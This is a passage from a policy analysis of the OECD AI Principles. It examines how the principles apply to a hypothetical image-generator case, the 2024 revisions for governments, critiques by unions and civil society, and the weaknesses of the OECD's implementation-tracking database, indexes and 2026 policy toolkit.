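Under 1.2, the company should have tested before launch whether users could make fake pictures of real people, and put limits in place. A ban on all pictures of politicians would have prevented this one, but it would also have prevented cartoons and satire. A narrower rule against realistic scenes of real people committing crimes, with a person to review disputed cases, fits the clause better. The company also has to protect its users' privacy. The OECD guidance describes a similar fictional firm, "Company V", which trains its generator on subscribers' data without properly informing them and lets private data leak into outputs. The OECD concludes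 that Company V is itself causing the harm to privacy rights.

Principle 1.3 applies to the candidate as well as the user, even though the candidate has never used the service. The company probably can't work out which training images contributed to the picture, so it could fairly rely on "where feasible and useful" to leave that out. It can describe the kinds of data the model was trained on. If it has kept suitable records, it can also confirm that the picture came from its service, which is probably what the candidate most needs to challenge the picture.

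Under Principle 1.4, the company should have considered marking its images so that others could identify them as AI-generated. Taking a screenshot can remove such marks, which is a reason to combine them with other measures. The company should also be able to stop generating realistic images of people without closing the whole service, and should have tested this before it needed to.

Under Principle 1.5, someone investigating the incident would ask for the model version, the test results, the filter settings and the name of whoever approved the launch. Without such records, the company couldn't show that it had behaved well, even if it had. The model's developer holds most of the records on training data, so its contract with the company should give the company a right to request them. The company will need the same right if a photographer complains that the service reproduces her work.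 The developer is accountable for how it trained the model, and the company for how it adapted and released the model.

### Changes for governments

| Recommendation | Main change | Reason | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Adds open science and open-source tools | Both have been critical to AI's development | Funding for shared tools and research |
| 2.2 | The digital ecosystem should be inclusive and sustainable | Many kinds of users need access to AI resources | Computing time for researchers and start-ups |
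| 2.3 | Adds interoperable governance and "outcome-based approaches" | The number of AI policies is growing worldwide | Rules that set results rather than methods, and joint work with foreign regulators |
| 2.4 | Adds social protection and the quality of public services | Displaced workers need support, and AI could improve services | Income support that displaced workers can actually claim |
| 2.5 | "Metrics" becomes "indicators" | A clearer term | Statistics that other countries can compare |

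The OECD's report explains "interoperable" governance as frameworks that are compatible and can deal with common problems, so countries' laws needn't be identical. A government could show, for example, that a company can reuse a risk assessment it made for another country. The wording on co-operation is fairly firm, since governments "should" co-operate across jurisdictions but need only "consider" controlled testing. However, the phrase "as appropriate" qualifies co-operation too.

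The heading of 2.4 did not change. It already had labour market "transformation" in 2019, although Menaf describes a significant shift to that word from "transition".

### The blog's case for the revision, and the critics

The OECD's post *Evolving with innovation* makes three arguments for the Principles, the first being that their non-binding status is a strength. Trade unions are sceptical of this. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC, 2024) called for binding laws in its statement to the ministerial meeting that adopted the revision. It cited OECD surveys in which 85% of respondents in finance and 76% in manufacturing reported that AI had increased their pace of work. It criticised "soft law", especially principles published by technology companies, but praised the OECD's Principles for their call for social dialogue, meaning talks between governments, employers and unions.

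After the meeting, TUAC's *OECD Ministerial Council overlooks collective bargaining and social dialogue* (2024) welcomed the revised text as a positive step but only "a starting point" for regulation. The blog post doesn't really disagree, since it concedes that the Principles "alone cannot shape trustworthy AI" and expects governments to adapt or create laws. But the unions express more urgency, and the post's "manageable pace" does little to address that.

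The post also defends using specific terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" instead of "ethics", which it considers subjective because values differ between cultures. This argument works well for transparency, since one can check whether a company disclosed something, but less well for fairness, which cultures also disagree about. The OECD still refers to "ethical implications" in 2.1 and the "ethical sharing of data" in 2.2.

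The blog post's least convincing argument is that the Principles address "tangible AI risks" such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the OECD handles by other means. That describes much of the revision, but not the origin of the override clause. The OECD's report justified the clause by citing discussions of humans losing control of AI, which is usually what people mean by hypothetical AI risks. The OECD's press release put the clause first in its list of key changes, while the blog post mentions only "robust safety protocols". In the post's defense, an off switch is just as useful against ordinary faults, and the clause never mentions loss of control. Still, the post doesn't tell readers that concern about losing control shaped the text.

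More recent criticism concerns the 2026 guidance, which is meant to help companies apply the Principles. TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* says the guidance lacks concrete steps for specific risks and ignores the use of AI against unions. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from the civil society network OECD Watch, criticizes the guidance for not listing harms or addressing governments that misuse AI, but calls it useful.

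The unions overstate part of their case. The OECD guidance includes a scenario in which an employer uses AI surveillance to identify and dismiss workers it believes are organising a union, and the software's maker is treated as partly responsible. It also covers the mental health of people who label disturbing images for training data. But these examples illustrate how to assign responsibility. They don't tell an employer what to do about surveillance at work, so the unions' complaint about missing steps is still valid.

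*The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the OECD's blog, claims the opposite, that the guidance offers "comprehensive coverage of all risk areas" from the standards behind it. The post doesn't respond to the critics directly, but it promises an online tool, due later in 2026, that will include use cases. OECD Watch plans to press for cases on the most serious risks and the most important types of company.

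## How to judge whether the Principles are being put into practice

The OECD tracks implementation mainly through a database of governments' own descriptions of their AI policies. These descriptions are good evidence of what governments intend to do, but weak evidence that AI systems have become safer or fairer. Judging a particular government also requires reading its national rules and any evaluations of them.

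### How the OECD collects its evidence

Since 2020 the OECD has run a survey of national AI policies. Twice a year it asks an official in each participating government, the national contact point, to report new policies and details such as their budgets and target groups. The answers go into a public database on OECD.AI. In July 2025 the OECD replaced the original database with the Policy Navigator, which has better filters and shows when each entry last changed. Governments can now add a policy at any time, but contact points still carry out their twice-yearly checks. According to OECD (2025), OECD analysts also submit entries.

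The database has grown quickly. OECD (2021) counted more than 600 policies in over 60 countries. By January 2024, according to the OECD report to ministers, it held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Adherents and the EU had reported 850 of these, including 41 national AI strategies. The Policy Navigator opened with over 1,300 initiatives. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, the technical documentation for a tool released in June 2026, gives the latest count as 2,297, from more than 80 jurisdictions.

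Part of the latest increase, of about three-quarters in a year, reflects better collection rather than more government activity. Before releasing the tool, the OECD searched for missing policies and uploaded them so that each topic would have enough examples. It had also planned to import initiatives from a project on the EU's coordinated AI plan.

The OECD has published two reports based largely on this material. The 2021 report covers only the five recommendations to governments. The 2023 report covers all ten Principles and describes national strategies, the bodies that oversee them, and approaches to regulation. The blog's post *How countries are implementing the OECD Principles for Trustworthy AI* draws on the 2023 report. That report offers examples to help policymakers learn from one another, rather than to test whether the policies worked.

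In its more ambitious report to ministers, the OECD concluded that "evidence indicates progress" for each of the ten Principles. But the evidence is mostly a list of what governments have launched or proposed. Jobs and skills (2.4) was the only Principle on which the OECD plainly added that governments needed to do more, particularly to monitor AI's effect on the labour market.

### Citations, requirements and measured effects

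The easiest evidence to find is a policy that cites the Principles. For example, the UK's 2023 white paper on AI regulation sets out non-binding principles based on the OECD's and leaves regulators to apply them in their own sectors. This shows that the OECD influenced the drafting, but not that any regulator has changed what it does. Policies that cite the Principles also vary in how much of them they adopt. The OECD says that Italy's strategy implements the Principles, while Lithuania's includes "some" of them.

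A rule that requires what the Principles ask for is better evidence. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal institutions to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before launching an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions. Outsiders can check compliance by looking for the published assessment of a system in use. But the directive doesn't cover banks or private employers, and a completed assessment shows only that officials considered the risks, not that they reduced them.

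The report to ministers is sometimes loose about what counts as a rule. It lists Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act under four different Principles, although it was still a bill. It also lists a 2016 French law on the transparency of government algorithms, which predates the Principles by three years. France deserves credit for doing what Principle 1.3 recommends, but the law wasn't a result of the Principles.

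Measured effects on AI systems or people are much rarer. The closest case is Norway, whose government described its results at an OECD forum in June 2025. Digital Watch's account of the session, *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* (2025), reports that AI raised the tax administration's fraud detection rate from 12% to 85% and brought in an extra 110 million kroner. AI analysis of X-rays also let about 2,000 patients go home without waiting for a result and cut waiting times by 79 days.

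The 79 days are more plausibly a total for all 2,000 patients, or about an hour each, than the time saved by each person waiting to go home. It is also unclear whether 85% is the share of all fraud that the tax office caught or the share of flagged cases that turned out to be fraud. The second would be more useful to honest taxpayers who want to know their chances of being wrongly accused.

Even if the figures are right, they measure the benefits of using AI, not of following the Principles. To measure the latter in Canada, for instance, researchers could compare wrong decisions and successful appeals before and after the directive took effect, ideally alongside similar systems that it didn't cover. The report to ministers contains no such measurement.

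### Why counting policies is not enough

Counting policies gives each one the same weight. The report to ministers mentions a French research programme worth €445 million and a British online survey with just over 400 responses, and each would count as one policy.

Many policies also count towards several Principles. The OECD linked over 300 initiatives to Principle 1.1, about 290 to 2.1, 400 to 2.2 and over 200 to 2.4. These add up to nearly 1,200, more than the whole database held at the time. The report gives no such totals for Principles 1.2 to 1.5, which cover rights, transparency, safety and accountability, although these are the counts many people would most want.

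A count does not measure what government programmes achieve, only how many were started. A country with fifty programmes could still run an unfair benefits system that one well-enforced law could have prevented.

The most thorough independent check of the database is *Building Trust in AI* (2023), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a senior fellow there, went through all 814 initiatives on the site in August 2022 and compared them with what governments published at home. Four were duplicates and about 30 were blank, which left 780. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of these, but Aaronson found four evaluations.

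| What she found for the 48 claimed evaluations | Number |
|---|---|
| An evaluation | 4 |
| Something labelled an evaluation, but without a methodology | 3 |
| No link to an evaluation | 27 |
| A report rather than an evaluation | 8 |
| A link to an error page | 3 |
| A link to a government website without the evaluation | 2 |
| A document that she couldn't effectively translate | 1 |

Aaronson judged the four evaluations useful and credible but not completely independent. She also found out-of-date entries, and she could find no evidence on national websites of some activities, such as public consultations.

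The OECD replied that it encourages countries to evaluate the initiatives, but that most dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to do so. Its staff added that contact points may not know what every agency is doing, and that some report everything while others report less. The point about timing was reasonable for new programmes, but CIGI notes that some had begun decades earlier.

Four is best treated as a minimum, because an evaluation may exist without a link to it, and the untranslated document was a Japanese government evaluation. But even if the true number were several times higher, governments would have evaluated very few of their programmes. A year later, the OECD's report to ministers described monitoring and evaluation mechanisms for national strategies as "still rare".

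The same method works for a single policy. A reader can follow the link in the OECD's entry to the national source, check whether the policy is in force and whom it binds, and then look for a document that compares the policy's results with its aims and explains how the comparison was made. If the link is dead, the reader can search the responsible ministry's website before concluding that nothing happened.

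### What the Adherents said

In December 2023 the OECD sent a questionnaire to the government delegates in its AI working party. Most who replied were positive about having adhered to the Recommendation. They said the Principles had given them a basis for national policy and helped them align it with other countries' policies.

Their main difficulty was turning broad, values-based principles into practical measures. Some also lacked technical knowledge or money. Several said the Principles might not be enough to deal with AI's risks and that governments also needed other measures, such as regulation. One thought more work might be needed to assess how effective the Principles were, especially against risks from the most advanced systems. Some wanted the OECD to set up ways to monitor and benchmark implementation, which suggests they didn't consider the existing survey sufficient.

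In the survey, the OECD's chart of the opportunities that governments saw in generative AI is based on 17 replies, and its chart of the risks on seven, although 46 countries had adhered to the Principles at the time. The text says that "most Adherents" saw cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks, but most of seven could be as few as four. The OECD doesn't give the number of replies to the other questions. Governments' comments about their difficulties are more useful than the charts, because governments have little reason to exaggerate their own problems to the OECD.

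The OECD blog post *Evolving with innovation* argues more confidently that wide adoption of the Principles "underscores their effectiveness in coordinating policy through shared values". The EU and the Council of Europe both adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, which gives the claim about coordination some support. But wide adoption does not show that the Principles have produced results, because governments can easily sign a non-binding text, and the survey suggests that some signatories were unsure what to do next.

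### What the OECD's tools can show

The same blog post recommends several tools on OECD.AI, including the first three in this table. The OECD.AI Index is newer and dates from February 2026.

| Tool | Useful for finding | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Country policy dashboards | Policies that a government has reported | Whether anyone enforces them, and whether they work |
| AI Incidents Monitor | Harms and hazards that the press has covered | Harms nobody reported, and harms that a policy prevented |
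| Catalogue of Tools & Metrics | Methods for making AI trustworthy | Who uses a method, and how well it works for them |
| OECD.AI Index | Relative strengths and weaknesses of OECD members | Whether a country has done enough |

The incidents monitor is the only one of the four that starts from harm instead of policy. The OECD uses press reports because organisations don't disclose many incidents, but this makes national totals hard to compare. A country with more AI in use, or more journalists writing about it, can look worse than one where the same failures go unnoticed. The monitor is better for finding individual cases. Someone could choose an incident and find out whether the government investigated, whether the people affected could challenge the outcome, and whether anything changed.

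The catalogue held over 700 tools in early 2024, but only 34 specifically addressed generative AI. It can help a company that doesn't know how to test its system. Because citing the catalogue alone proves nothing, a company that cites it should be able to show the results it got from a tool.

The index combines many indicators into scores for five components, one for each recommendation to governments. It has no component for the values-based principles, and it doesn't yet cover Adherents outside the OECD. The OECD warns that the index is neither a ranking nor "an absolute measure of implementation". It also advises care when comparing years, because the indicators and data may change.

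Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) includes at least two indexes that offer a second opinion from outside the OECD. The Global Index on Responsible AI measures how countries implement responsible AI, and the AI and Democratic Values Index covers both policies and practices. Other well-known indexes measure things like investment or readiness to adopt AI, and a country can score well on these without protecting anyone's rights.

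### The toolkit of 2026

The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit is meant to address the complaint that the Principles are hard to apply. Costa Rica started the project after struggling to turn the Principles into policy while writing its AI strategy. At the forum in June 2025, Costa Rica's representative, Marlon Avalos, argued that if a stable and technically skilled country had this problem, others would too. The OECD released the first version of the toolkit on 2 June 2026.

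The toolkit combines a questionnaire about what a government has in place with a search for examples from other countries. The worksheet from OECD (2026) includes questions about whether the national strategy defines responsibilities, timelines and monitoring mechanisms, and whether it has a multi-year budget. These questions are also useful for outsiders, since a strategy without money or a timetable may never be carried out.

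The questionnaire, though, provides little evidence of implementation. Governments assess themselves, and their answers stay private, according to the OECD's FAQ page, *AI Policy Toolkit*. "No" and "Don't know" share a single box, so an official who has never heard of a monitoring mechanism gives the same answer as one who knows there isn't one. The OECD did not make the toolkit a compliance audit because the governments it consulted wanted guidance without a ranking. That probably makes officials more willing to use it and answer honestly, but it means the public can't check their answers.

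The examples need checking too. The OECD doesn't vet governments' submissions for effectiveness, so a policy can appear as an example without evidence that it worked. The search also draws on 58 posts from the OECD's blog, which carry the usual disclaimer. The toolkit shows each source document beside the AI-generated answer, and anyone relying on an answer should check what kind of document it came from.

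In the blog post announcing the toolkit, OECD (2026), the writer hopes to point within a year to concrete cases where the toolkit "moved a country from principle to practice". The writer proposes to judge the toolkit by the policies it helps shape. That is a fair test of a tool for policymakers, but someone will still have to find out what those policies achieve.

### Recent posts and the next review

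Two posts from September 2026, listed on the front page of the OECD's *The AI Wonk Blog*, deal with newer problems of implementation raised by agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out a series of actions with little supervision. One covers what practitioners have learned from deploying these systems, and the other covers governments that let the systems act on their behalf. Such a government is itself an AI actor, so it should be able to show who can stop an agent and how to trace its actions.

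The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery*, published on the blog in November, describes how governments in Southeast Asia are trying to benefit from AI while managing its risks. The region hosted two of the four workshops that shaped the toolkit, yet Singapore was its only Adherent at the end of 2023. Governments can put the Principles into practice without signing the Recommendation, so a list of Adherents doesn't show which governments are doing so.

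The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI* provide new material on companies. They analyse what organisations submitted under the second version of the Hiroshima reporting scheme. Reporting is voluntary, so the submissions are more likely to describe the practices of organisations that are comfortable disclosing them.

The Digital Policy Committee's next report to the Council is due in May 2029, when the programmes that the OECD thought might be too new to evaluate will be nine or ten years old.
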